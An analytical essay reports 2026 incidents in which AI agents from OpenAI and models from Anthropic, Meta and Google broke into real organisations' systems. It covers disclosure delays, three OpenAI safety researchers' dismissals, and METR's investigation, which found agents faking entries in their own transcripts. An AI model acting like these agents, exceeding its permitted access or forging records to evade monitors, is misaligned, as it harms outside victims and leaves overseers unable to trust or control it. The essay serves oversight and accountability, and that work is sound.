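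OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes failures that the company's earlier tests had missed and that appeared during limited internal use of a model built for long tasks. OpenAI paused access, built new tests and monitoring, and then restored limited access. It concluded that the experience reinforced the value of iterative deployment. OpenAI published this account on July 20, the day its investigators connected its agents with the attack on Hugging Face.

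That example is a fair but limited reply to Robinson. Trial and error can work when the people who see an error can get the work stopped. Between May and July, OpenAI's errors were for a long time small enough to learn from, but it did not connect them until another company had been hacked. Airlines also learn from failures, including near misses, so Robinson's own comparison partly supports better reporting of small failures. Better reporting does not answer his stronger point, that some failures may be too large to learn from afterwards.

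### Hindsight and concealment

OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some of the early signals could have led it to respond sooner. The on-call staff made their decision on June 27 without that hindsight, and it is hard to judge without knowing how many other alarms they handled that month and how many turned out to be harmless. OpenAI's report does not include these figures.

The closest available figure on alarm rates is for a different system, OpenAI's internal coding agents. *OpenAI Deploys GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents for Misalignment Risks* (Ellis, 2026) reports that by March 2026 a monitor for those agents had produced about 1,000 moderate alerts in five months, or six or seven a day, and none at the highest level. Many of the alerts came from deliberate attempts to test the monitor. Nobody outside OpenAI can say whether the research systems produced alarms at a similar rate, but if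 they did, staff would have had some reason to be sceptical of any single one.

A flood of false alarms does not explain June 27 very well, because the responders investigated the alert instead of dismissing it, and they correctly identified the message board. The team in late May had also seen a real problem. As far as anyone can tell, both groups lacked a rule requiring them to pass on what they found. The false alarm rate also matters for the new default. If most severe alerts turn out to be false, pausing after 30 minutes will be expensive and staff will be tempted to find reasons not to. OpenAI could show whether staff are following the rule by publishing how often responders paused a run and how often they let one continue.

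Nothing published shows that anyone at OpenAI hid the agents' escape from colleagues or deliberately avoided finding out about it. The emails come closest, since executives reportedly heard that monitoring was poor and chose not to improve it. But that is very different from suspecting a particular escape and refusing to look into it. The explanation that best fits the record is that people failed to connect the facts. As at Cruise, several people had the crucial information, but nobody was responsible for passing it to those who needed it.

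That judgement depends heavily on OpenAI's own account. METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, independently reviewed the agents' behaviour but not the decisions of OpenAI's staff. OpenAI says it is still examining the processes that shaped its response before the attack. The May team's messages and the on-call notes from June 27 would settle most of what remains unclear, including whether anyone asked for the work to stop and was refused. Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed OpenAI, and other states have asked it to preserve internal documents, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), so investigators may eventually read those messages and notes.

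## How long AI companies took to find and disclose other intrusions by their models

OpenAI disclosed on July 21, 2026, that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, which gave other AI companies reason to check their own models' activity. Over the next two months, the public learned that models from Anthropic, Meta and Google had also broken into real organisations' systems, and that an OpenAI agent had got into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. All these intrusions took place between April and June.

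The delay between an intrusion and its public announcement includes the time a company takes to discover the intrusion, tell those affected, and then tell the public. A company can be quick at one of these steps and slow at another. Discovery depends mostly on the company's monitoring, while disclosure depends on people who already know about the intrusion.

| Case | What prompted the discovery | From event to discovery | From discovery to telling those affected | From there to telling the public |
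|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: three organisations | A search of its own records after OpenAI's disclosure | 12 to 16 weeks for the earliest (April to July 24) | 3 days (July 27), though one organisation had still not responded on July 30 | 3 days (July 30) |
| Meta: an outside service | Apparently a notice from its testing vendor | About 8 to 13 weeks (May to late July) | Unknown | Unknown; Meta went public on August 5 |
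| Google: three companies | A notice from the same vendor | About 8 to 13 weeks (May to late July) | Unknown; Google says it told all three | Unknown; Google confirmed the intrusions on September 18 |
| OpenAI: the Medicare portal | A search of its own records after the Hugging Face break-in | At most 55 days (June 18 to August 12) | At least 29 days (September 10) | 14 days (September 24, by the Australian government) |

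As far as the public record shows, none of the four discoveries resulted from an employee's warning, a victim's complaint or a journalist's question. A journalist's question did lead to Google's disclosure.

### Anthropic: a one-day search, three months late

The Anthropic, Meta and Google intrusions all happened in tests run by Irregular, a security firm that evaluates AI models for their developers. In these tests, called capture-the-flag exercises, a model has to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The test machines were supposed to be cut off from the internet but were not.

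Anthropic started searching its records on Thursday, July 23. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), staff stopped all cyber evaluations that day after finding transcripts in which the company's model Claude might have reached the internet. By Friday they had identified all three incidents. They reviewed 141,006 test runs, six of which involved a break-in.

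In four of the six runs, Claude could not reach its fictional target and attacked a real company with the same name. It took credentials and got into a database holding several hundred rows of the company's live data. In another run, Claude published a malicious software package on a public registry. The package stayed there for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and Claude stole the company's credentials and used them to get further into its systems. In the sixth run, a model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

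Anthropic told Irregular on the Monday and began contacting the three organisations. The two it reached had not noticed the intrusions. Anthropic published its account on Thursday, a week after the search began, while still trying to reach the third. It did not separately explain why it moved so quickly, but it urged other AI companies to search their own records and warned that details might change.

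No victim had complained when Anthropic began its review, so the company's description of it as proactive is fair in that sense, but Anthropic started looking only after OpenAI's announcement. It then took one day to find incidents that had gone unnoticed since as early as April. Anthropic concedes that watching the tests in real time would have helped reveal the problem sooner, and that it and Irregular could have reviewed the transcripts or network logs more thoroughly.

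### Google and Meta: told by their vendor

Irregular says it notified the relevant AI companies in late July (Sabin, 2026, *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*). Anthropic had told Irregular about its own findings on July 27, so Anthropic's search may have led Irregular to the other cases. No published account confirms this. If it is right, OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic's search, and at least two more companies learned of intrusions by their models as a result, within about ten days.

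Less is known about Meta than about the other companies. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Meta's model hacked a real outside service, and dates the incidents in Irregular's tests to May. Meta disclosed the hack publicly within about two weeks of the vendor's notice. It is unclear when Meta told the service, or why it disclosed the hack publicly when it did.

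Google learned of three intrusions by its Gemini model at the end of July and disclosed them only when the Wall Street Journal asked about them in September, according to Anews' *Google confirms AI model breached 3 real firms during May security test* (2026). In one case, Gemini guessed passwords until it got into a company's system. In the other two, it used other companies' credentials that it found in public code repositories. Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL’s Gemini Breached Three Real Companies During Cybersecurity Test, Says Report* adds that Google says it notified all three companies and the federal authorities, but the article doesn't give the dates of those notifications.

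Google said it had not told the public because Gemini had done no harm and had stopped each time it identified the target as real. The company compared the episode to a bug bounty programme, in which an organisation invites security researchers to look for flaws and report them. The comparison fits what Google says it did afterwards, but not the intrusions themselves, because these three companies had not invited anyone to look for flaws.

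Google's argument has some force if only the victims need to know, but disclosure can also lead other companies to find intrusions by their own models. Anthropic found its incidents because OpenAI had disclosed a different one. If a company keeps a harmless intrusion to itself, another company may miss a harmful one. Disclosure by Google could have mattered a good deal at the end of July, when Google received its notice, but it mattered less by September because three other developers had already disclosed incidents in Irregular's tests.

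### OpenAI: 29 days from record to email

The Medicare intrusion happened while an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending, not during a hacking test, and did not involve Irregular. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament, reports that the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another health agency. It then broke into a portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, on June 18 in the United States (early on June 19 in Australia) and retrieved public and non-public data. The portal held statistics on healthcare use, not patients' records.

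After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI searched through billions of past training and test runs. Its security team had recorded the Medicare intrusion by August 12. The company emailed Services Australia on September 10, 84 days after the intrusion. Acting prime minister Richard Marles, who had met Sam Altman earlier that month, said Altman did not mention the breach, according to Guardian reporting relayed in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026). Nothing published shows whether Altman knew about the breach when they met.

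OpenAI sent the email to a public address for reporting security flaws. Services Australia checked that inbox once a day and opened the email almost 36 hours after it arrived. Its staff then spent several days confirming the flaw, and the prime minister's office heard about the intrusion nine days after the email. OpenAI had presented the matter as a "security vulnerability", which may have slowed the response. An agency can reasonably take a few days to check a stranger's tip about a flaw, but it would probably move faster if a company phoned to admit that its own software had already used the flaw to break in.

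The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced the breach on September 24. He criticised OpenAI's delay but also said the government would examine why its own systems had not detected the intrusion (Jose and Thomas, 2026, *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’*). OpenAI is not solely responsible for the last 14 days before the announcement, because officials were still investigating and worried that the company might disclose the breach before they were ready.

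#### The testimony of October 6

Jason Kwon, by then OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised to an Australian parliamentary inquiry on October 6. He said OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts before it spoke to those affected, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026). KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that he also said nobody contacted ministers because staff had seen the breach as a technical matter and wanted to deal with their technical counterparts. Kwon said the company had learned that it is "better to inform, even with partial information".

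Wanting to get the facts right is a respectable reason for a short delay, but the extra weeks did not achieve that here. OpenAI wrote in its email that it had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), published on September 28, apologised for the company's handling of the incidents and stated that the model had retrieved credentials, as The Business Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* reports. An incomplete notice in August and a later correction would have been better for Services Australia, which could have changed the credentials and closed the security hole in the meantime.

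OpenAI also had more to deal with than Anthropic. By October it had informed more than 100 organisations of incidents involving its agents, whereas Anthropic's July review had identified three to contact. The larger workload may explain some of the 29 days, but it is a poor reason to make a government agency wait for the rest of the investigation, because a first notice needs only a few lines on what happened, when, and whom to call.

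Kwon told the inquiry that OpenAI now notifies those affected even when it does not fully understand what happened. He said that the week before, the company's new real-time monitoring of training had allowed it to alert the New South Wales government to another hack within 48 hours. One case is weak evidence, but together with Anthropic's three days it suggests that a deadline of about 72 hours from discovery is realistic.

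### Searching old records

A company that waits for reports learns only about problems somebody has noticed. Services Australia had not noticed the intrusion, and Kwon agreed that it might never have been discovered without OpenAI's email. A search of old records can find incidents even if the victim is unaware of them and no employee is willing to speak up. It can also show how common a problem is. Anthropic could report that six of 141,006 runs had gone wrong, whereas Uber had no such rate for its operators' phone use.

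Spot checks are unlikely to catch a failure this rare. If Anthropic had picked 1,000 of those runs at random, it would have had only about a 4 per cent chance of including any of the six. It had to go through all of them, or filter them for a sign such as a connection to an outside address.

A search also has to cover the right records. Anthropic's July review covered cybersecurity evaluations. A similar review at OpenAI would have missed the Medicare intrusion, because that agent was researching health spending. Anthropic later searched "hundreds of millions of transcripts" for unauthorised access to Australian government sites. Its head of safeguards, Dave Orr, told the inquiry, "We haven't found anything like this and we have looked." That is much more informative than saying the company knows of no such incidents, though how much more depends on whether the search would have recognised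 an intrusion. A company can test this by adding records of known incidents to the transcripts and counting how many the search finds.

Anthropic's search took only a day, and a company has less excuse for not knowing about intrusions when a search is that quick. OpenAI's wider review covers about 50 petabytes of data and uses around 7,000 specialised chips, at more than $500,000 a day. AI models do much of the reading, and a review on that scale may not have been practical a few years ago. A company facing such costs can start with the runs in which a model had some route to the internet.

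A company cannot find past intrusions that left no record. In the example of the monitor that was off for nine hours, the company cannot find out what the agent did during that time if the monitor's output was the only record of its actions. The lawyers who investigated Cruise had the same problem when they tried to find out who had seen the photographs of the accident. Routine deletion also destroys records, so a company should suspend it as soon as it suspects a problem. OpenAI's review goes back to November 2025, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026), so it cannot show what agents did before then. A company that reports finding nothing should therefore also say which systems and months its records cover.

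### Intrusions that nobody has disclosed

The table includes only intrusions that were found and disclosed, so its four cases do not show how many others exist. The delays in it are probably shorter than the delays across all intrusions, because it omits those that nobody has found yet and those that companies found but kept quiet about. The public might still not know about Google's case if the Journal had not asked.

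The four examples are also not independent. Irregular told Sabin that the Gemini intrusions involved the same security issues as those at the other companies. Constantin argues that the episode is more about how AI companies manage a supplier than about four companies each losing control of a model. On that reading, the table contains two failures: a misconfigured test environment that affected several developers, and OpenAI's poor containment of its own agents. Two failures are too few to rank the companies, and a developer with no disclosed intrusions may have better safeguards or may not have searched for intrusions.

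Australia's government is considering a law that would make AI companies report such incidents, and both OpenAI and Anthropic told the inquiry they would welcome one. A reporting duty could shorten the second and third intervals. It would do little to shorten the first, because companies can report only what they have found, and a duty that begins at discovery gives them a reason not to look for incidents. To counter that incentive, the law would also have to require companies to keep records of what their agents do and search them regularly.

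## The dismissal of three OpenAI safety researchers

On October 1, 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI says all three mishandled sensitive information. The researchers say they were doing their jobs and shared nothing confidential, and they believe the company punished them for putting safety first.

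Nobody has published the evidence that would settle why OpenAI dismissed the three researchers, so it is not established that the company punished them for reporting a concealed failure. The danger they had warned about, that AI models were becoming harder to monitor, was also known inside the company, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had publicly voiced the same worry. The dispute shows how easily an employee and a company can disagree about whether a conversation with an outside expert was ordinary work or a leak.

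### The inquiry

Many AI models write out their reasoning step by step before they answer. Developers can read this "chain of thought" for signs of misbehaviour, as OpenAI did when it investigated its agents. In 2025, before they joined OpenAI, Korbak and Balesni led a paper that urged companies to preserve this ability, which they could lose by adopting new model designs that let a model do more of its reasoning without writing it down.

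On September 1, 2026, the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's latest model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. Pachocki called the report "confused". Within weeks, OpenAI told staff that it was investigating a leak. The fullest account of what followed is Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal article. OpenAI's security investigators called in Korbak, Balesni and Wang, among others, and asked the three to unlock their personal phones. The investigators suspected them of passing details of OpenAI's model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, then the chief scientist of Redwood Research. They saw on the phones that some of the three had set Signal, an encrypted messaging app, to automatically delete their messages with Greenblatt. A week later, OpenAI called the three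 to separate meetings, all at 2 p.m., and dismissed them.

The three deny that they were The Information's source and say they don't know who was. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni argue that they had no reason to leak, because the article undermined their efforts to get companies to agree on limits. That is a fair point about motive, though someone worried about an opaque design could also want the public to know about it. Greenblatt told the Journal that he never shares confidential information with reporters. OpenAI has not publicly accused any of the three of being the source, so the leak may have prompted the inquiry without being the reason for the dismissals.

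### Korbak: talking to the investigators

Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR's review of the agents' behaviour. METR had hired Greenblatt as a contractor to help read the logs, so talking to him about the investigation was part of Korbak's job. Korbak says they communicated on OpenAI's internal Slack and on Signal. The dispute is about what Korbak told Greenblatt and which app he used.

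OpenAI gave him its reasons only verbally, according to his post, as reported in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). The company told him the problem was how he had communicated with METR, but didn't specify what he had said or when. He later told the Journal that the company had objected to "unsanctioned channels".

In the letter, the three write that the investigation was unprecedented, that OpenAI was making up its policies as it went along, and that Korbak made every effort to follow them. OpenAI insists that the policies were clear. Both could be partly right, since a company can have a clear general rule about approved apps but no rule for working with outside investigators.

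People at OpenAI had also disagreed over how much METR should see. Mia Glaese, the vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep outside groups away from OpenAI's intellectual property, while Korbak argued internally that METR would not get enough access. His managers might have resented this, and his view might also have inclined him to share more than they wanted.

### Balesni: sharing a proposal

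Greenblatt had drafted a proposal for AI companies to avoid designs that hide a model's reasoning. Balesni posted a link to it in an OpenAI Slack channel whose two dozen members included Pachocki. By August, Balesni and several colleagues had written a similar proposal, which he says he discussed with a board member and a senior executive. He also says that OpenAI authorised him to speak with Greenblatt about it, and that he then sent Greenblatt a version without company secrets.

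KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) quotes Balesni on his dismissal. He says OpenAI told him that it no longer trusted him because he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as a hint that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies.

If Balesni's account is accurate, he did most of what a careful employee should do. But permission to discuss a proposal does not necessarily cover sending a draft, and someone removing secrets from a document can misjudge what is secret. Even the fact that OpenAI was considering a certain kind of design might have been sensitive. The authorisation and the draft would show whether he went beyond what OpenAI had allowed, but neither is public.

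### Wang: an executive's inbox

Some early reports, such as Mint's *OpenAI fires 3 AI safety researchers for allegedly sharing confidential company information*, said that all three researchers had given private information to an outside safety organisation. Wang says that OpenAI gave her a different reason, that she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email.

According to the letter, the executive had given her access to the executive's inbox for recruiting. When she no longer needed the access, she asked the IT department to remove it, but the department failed to do so, and her email program mixed the two inboxes. In September she opened a sensitive message by mistake, told the executive within minutes and asked IT again to remove her access. She says she did not share the contents with anyone.

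An OpenAI spokeswoman told the Journal that the company had no problem with the access itself, which leaves open what it did object to. The researchers mention rumours that somebody shared a board-level memo, but say OpenAI never raised this with them. OpenAI's mail logs should show how many of the executive's messages Wang opened, which matters because a single accidental click would be very different from a habit.

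### OpenAI's reasons

OpenAI has commented on the misconduct several times without specifying what it was. Geo News' *OpenAI firings* (2026) reports that the company said on October 1 that the three had violated its policies on "accessing and handling" sensitive information. The word "accessing" may refer to Wang. In an October 9 statement, OpenAI's research leaders wrote that the breach went beyond what the three had described in their letter; Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* includes the full statement. KJZZ reports that OpenAI also told NPR that the three had broken policies more than once, and not only in their work with an outside evaluation group.

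The research leaders denied that OpenAI had ever dismissed anyone for raising concerns. They also wrote that the company would remain "extremely forgiving" of good-faith mistakes. That is hard to reconcile with Wang's account, so either her account leaves something out or OpenAI was less forgiving than it claims.

OpenAI said it generally keeps employment matters private. That is a good reason not to publish the details, but a poor one for withholding them from the researchers. Balesni has invited the company to write to the three directly. OpenAI could tell each of them privately which policy they had broken and when, without revealing secrets to outsiders.

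The researchers' explanation, that OpenAI wanted to get rid of critics, has some circumstantial support. All three had been outspoken in September. Balesni had posted that AI was more than 10 per cent likely to kill everyone, and Korbak wrote that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and very happy to be allowed to say so, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info*. But 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition in favour of "pacing", a term Wang had coined for slowing AI development so that safety work can catch up. Sam Altman later endorsed the idea, so supporting it can hardly have been enough to get someone dismissed.

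Balesni has suggested a less sinister possibility. The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* reports that part of him wishes it had been a badly run investigation by paranoid and exhausted people after a difficult summer. OpenAI had reason to be nervous, since police had arrested a man accused of bugging its meeting rooms weeks earlier, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. Nothing published rules out a leak, retaliation or a botched inquiry, and the explanation may differ for each of the three people.

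### Consulting, reporting and leaking

The engineer who found that a monitor had been off for nine hours could take the same log to several people outside their team.

| What the engineer does | Example | What usually decides whether it is allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Consults | Asks an outside evaluator whether the gap makes the test worthless | Whether the company has approved the person, the subject and the channel |
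| Reports | Tells the board or a regulator that the test report is wrong | Whether company policy or the law protects a report to that recipient |
| Leaks | Sends the log to a friend at another AI company | Nothing permits it |

Sending the log to a journalist could be a leak or, in limited circumstances, a disclosure that the law protects.

These distinctions are much harder to keep in conversation. Within a few months, Greenblatt was the chief scientist of a safety nonprofit, the author of a proposal on model design, and a contractor in the investigation of OpenAI's agents. METR has since hired him. In August, Korbak could properly discuss the agents' logs with Greenblatt, but not OpenAI's architectures. Two people who talk every day in the same chat can move from one subject to the other in a couple of messages without noticing.

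The researchers describe the conversations with Greenblatt as part of their work, while OpenAI describes them as a breach of its rules on information. Neither side calls them whistleblowing. Korbak and Balesni had separately warned colleagues and executives about opaque designs. Those warnings fit the broad definition of whistleblowing, but OpenAI denies that it dismissed anyone over them. Whether California law would protect such conduct depends partly on facts that neither side has disclosed.

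A company can specify in advance what staff may share with outsiders. In October Anthropic told its staff that they should share information with METR, whose people were to get access like an employee's, except in certain categories. One is model architectures, which Anthropic considers especially likely to leak. Staff can follow such a rule without guessing. But the architecture itself may be the danger, as Korbak and Balesni believed, and then the rule stops staff from consulting an outside expert about it.

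An employee can sometimes avoid this problem by describing the effect without revealing the design. For example, they could tell an evaluator that reviewers who read the new model's reasoning catch only half as many planted violations as before. If even that is too secret, the company needs to name someone who is independent of the research managers and allowed to hear everything.

OpenAI had faced this problem before. Woo and Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking* that in April 2024 it dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, of its safety team, and Pavel Izmailov for alleged leaking. Aschenbrenner said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, according to The Free Press Journal. Whether or not his account is accurate, OpenAI had more than two years to tell its staff what they could show to outside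 researchers and how to get permission.

### Tracing a leak through personal phones

To trace the leak, OpenAI's investigators started from a news article, settled on a suspected go-between, and looked for his name on employees' own phones. Balesni and Korbak say that OpenAI's leaders cited their use of disappearing messages as a reason for dismissing them. A company spokeswoman said that OpenAI had not approved Signal for such use, but that using it was not the sole reason for the dismissals.

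Korbak calls disappearing messages a basic security practice throughout Silicon Valley. They protect secrets if someone steals a phone, but they also destroy evidence, and here that probably hurt the researchers more than OpenAI. If the researchers shared nothing confidential, the deleted messages would have been the best way to prove it.

OpenAI has objected to another company's alleged monitoring of its staff's private messages. Apple sued OpenAI in July 2026, alleging theft of trade secrets. The Straits Times' *OpenAI countersues Apple for stealing trade secrets* reports OpenAI's allegation that Apple's case relied on unauthorised monitoring of the personal messages of Chang Liu, who had already left Apple. In a court filing on November 27, OpenAI also alleged that Apple continues to access former employees' personal devices and accounts. Apple did not immediately respond to a request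 for comment.

OpenAI's own inquiry differed in that the company asked for the phones, and the three still worked there. But employees who think they could be fired for refusing are not very free to refuse, and no published account explains what would have happened if one of the three had refused.

Phone checks are a particular problem for people who report safety failures. Someone searching a phone for messages about model designs can also find messages to a regulator, a lawyer or a journalist about a broken safeguard. An anonymous hotline offers little protection if the reporter's phone contains a draft of the report. A company tracing a real leak could have an outside lawyer search for messages about the leaked subject and withhold everything else from managers.

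### What an unclear line does to those who stay

Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to outside groups or raise safety concerns. Wang worries that staff will be too frightened to tell auditors what is really going on, according to The Hans India. This evidence is second-hand and comes from people in a dispute with the company. OpenAI's research leaders replied that critical debates about safety happen there every day and that many of its researchers work productively with outside organisations.

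The fear would be reasonable even if OpenAI was right to dismiss all three. Their former colleagues know that the company punished something involving outside contacts, but not what. Those who want to keep their jobs will avoid anything that resembles it, which could mean giving an auditor short answers or not mentioning a doubt. An auditor would have trouble detecting this, because a frightened employee and one with nothing to report can give the same answer.

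The researchers asked OpenAI to explain clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. The company said it strongly agreed with their recommendations, but its public statement of October 9 did not include any such rules. If the policies are as clear as OpenAI says, it could easily publish the relevant ones. A few hypothetical examples of what is and is not allowed would help staff more than another assurance that the company welcomes debate.

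The researchers also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to break with METR, but that does not seem to have happened. Later in October, OpenAI announced that it had run a pilot in which researchers from METR and Redwood assessed its safety systems from inside the company, though METR said OpenAI had redacted some of the findings it could share.

### The letter from twenty members of Congress

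On October 29, twenty Democrats in the US House of Representatives, led by Greg Casar of Texas, wrote to Altman about the dismissals. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, reports that they sent 11 sets of questions and asked for answers by November 13. They asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why that justified dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups or oversight bodies. They wanted Altman to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information, and to keep OpenAI's most capable models paused until independent oversight was in place.

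The lawmakers asked the right questions but had partly assumed the answers. They described the three researchers as "apparent whistleblowers" whom OpenAI had fired for sharing information with a safety group, though they also noted the company's denial. The researchers deny sharing anything confidential, and Wang's account of her dismissal involves no outside group.

No reply from OpenAI had become public by early December, and none of the three researchers is known to have sued. On August 31, OpenAI answered an earlier letter from Casar about Hugging Face, but he called the response insufficient (Office of Rep. Greg Casar). The members of Congress who wrote the October letter were in the minority party and could not force the company to respond. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) points out that Democrats will gain the power to issue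 subpoenas when they take control of both chambers on January 3, 2027. A committee could then demand the policies, the authorisations and the investigators' findings.

### Anonymous warnings in November

Insiders kept talking to reporters after the dismissals. On November 24, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cited more than two dozen sources who thought the gap between AI's power and human control over it was widening dangerously fast. According to Daily Sabah, some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. One of their main worries was that models increasingly conceal their reasoning, which is close to what Korbak and Balesni had been warning about. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* adds that some employees feared their leaders would put profits before safety.

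OpenAI told Axios that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that Anthropic might hold back even if doing so hurt the company.

The report does not establish that OpenAI's treatment of the three drove its staff to the press. Anthropic's staff voiced the same fears, although the dismissals were at OpenAI, and agents had escaped over the summer, which gave people at both companies plenty to worry about. The report also does not prove that staff felt safe, since people may speak anonymously because they are afraid.

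Anonymity also limited what the warnings could achieve. Casar said the public deserved to hear directly from these employees, but he could not call them as witnesses without knowing their names. An outside evaluator with access to the unreleased models could have tested what the sources described, if staff felt free to say where to look.

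## What outside auditors and contractors can report

Unlike anonymous sources, outside evaluators can examine a company's records and report what they find under their own names. But they usually see only what the company shows them, and they often need its permission to publish. The investigation that followed the Hugging Face break-in is an unusually detailed example. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR spent six days at OpenAI's offices in July and August 2026 with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who was working as a contractor for METR.

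### What the investigators could look at

OpenAI and METR agreed on seven questions on July 29, the day the work began. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), all seven were about the agents: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the test encouraged them. OpenAI had asked for the last question. The questions did not cover how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the agents had got into its systems, or how well the company had investigated.

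It therefore also left out the employees who had seen warning signs. OpenAI set the period as June 26 to July 13, which excluded what its internal team saw in late May. The June 27 alert fell within the period, but the decision to continue the test was not among the seven questions.

METR had wanted a broader inquiry. In late July it called for independent investigations that would also trace misbehaviour to particular training runs and assess whether the developer's planned fixes would work, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR acknowledged that this could take weeks or months and that a narrower first investigation could establish basic facts sooner. Six days at OpenAI was enough time only for the narrower kind. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* fairly describes the work as a third-party assessment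 of "model behavior".

The investigators could not query the internal research model that ran about 95 per cent of the attacking agents. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model, and that its own researchers could not use it either. The investigators also had no direct access to OpenAI's infrastructure and had to request each set of data. They spoke with nine OpenAI researchers and found them forthcoming.

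### How they found out that most of the evidence was missing

On the first visit, OpenAI supplied about 80 transcripts of agents' work, then about 200 more. It had picked them by searching for signs of the intrusion. A full copy of the agents' message board arrived late on the last day. In their first draft, the investigators wrote that they could not draw confident conclusions because they did not know how complete the transcripts were.

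They tested this on their second visit by taking 100 random messages from the board and searching the transcripts for the agent that wrote each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and they found the author of only three. OpenAI repeated the check on about 300 messages and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30 per cent of the activity.

OpenAI had chosen to proceed without a broader dataset because assembling it would take too long. It now invited the investigators back and gave them about 1,200 transcripts, selected by a simple search they could check. They repeated their test and found the exact action behind 93 of 100 messages and a likely author for six more.

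The extra data changed the findings. The investigators learned only on their third visit that agents had successfully faked entries in their own transcripts, and they found faked entries in at least 96 transcripts. Jackson and Ford (2026) report in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem* that Greenblatt wrote that the investigators' understanding of what had happened "shifted greatly" during that visit. If the investigation had ended after two visits, as it easily could have, OpenAI would have had an independent report that missed the faked entries, without having hidden or edited anything.

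Nothing suggests that OpenAI chose the first transcripts to mislead. Searching for signs of an intrusion is a sensible way to find the agents responsible, and OpenAI helped to correct the problem. Other evaluators can use the same test if they have a second record that the company did not select for them. For the monitor that was off for nine hours, an evaluator could compare the monitor's log with the bills for computing time. Charges for agents during hours with no monitoring records would reveal the gap.

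The fuller data was still far too much for the investigators to read. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (the short chunks of text that a model processes), so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them, using about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI. The same model had run about 5 per cent of the attacking agents. Wijk and colleagues found errors in its analysis, expected they had missed others, and could not rule out that it had deliberately misled them. They also could not rule out subtler forgeries in the transcripts, or establish why a large group of agents stopped at the same moment early on July 12.

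### Who could edit the report

OpenAI agreed at the start that the investigators could describe the general scope and terms of their work, but it could redact any other nonpublic information. The investigators' private report contained more than 100 verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed only 30 in the published version, and the investigators paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI also removed details of how it had trained and used the internal model.

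The investigators had one useful safeguard, a statement at the top of the report that discloses whether OpenAI removed anything important that the two sides could not agree how to describe. In it, the investigators say that, except where the text notes otherwise, OpenAI redacted nothing "important to our conclusions". Readers therefore learn whether the people who saw the redacted material thought it mattered, though not what it was.

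OpenAI also commented on several drafts, and the investigators changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response. They admit that worry about discouraging other AI companies from inviting investigators affected their judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction, but they stand by their substantive claims. They deserve credit for disclosing this influence, though readers can't tell which passages would otherwise have been blunter.

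OpenAI received the first draft on August 1, and the report came out on August 26, the same day as OpenAI's own. Two further visits, which improved the report, took up much of the time in between, so it would be unfair to call this a delay by OpenAI. But a company that wanted to delay a report could keep sending comments. An agreement can prevent this by setting a date after which the evaluator may publish, with any outstanding redactions marked.

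### The evaluator's bind

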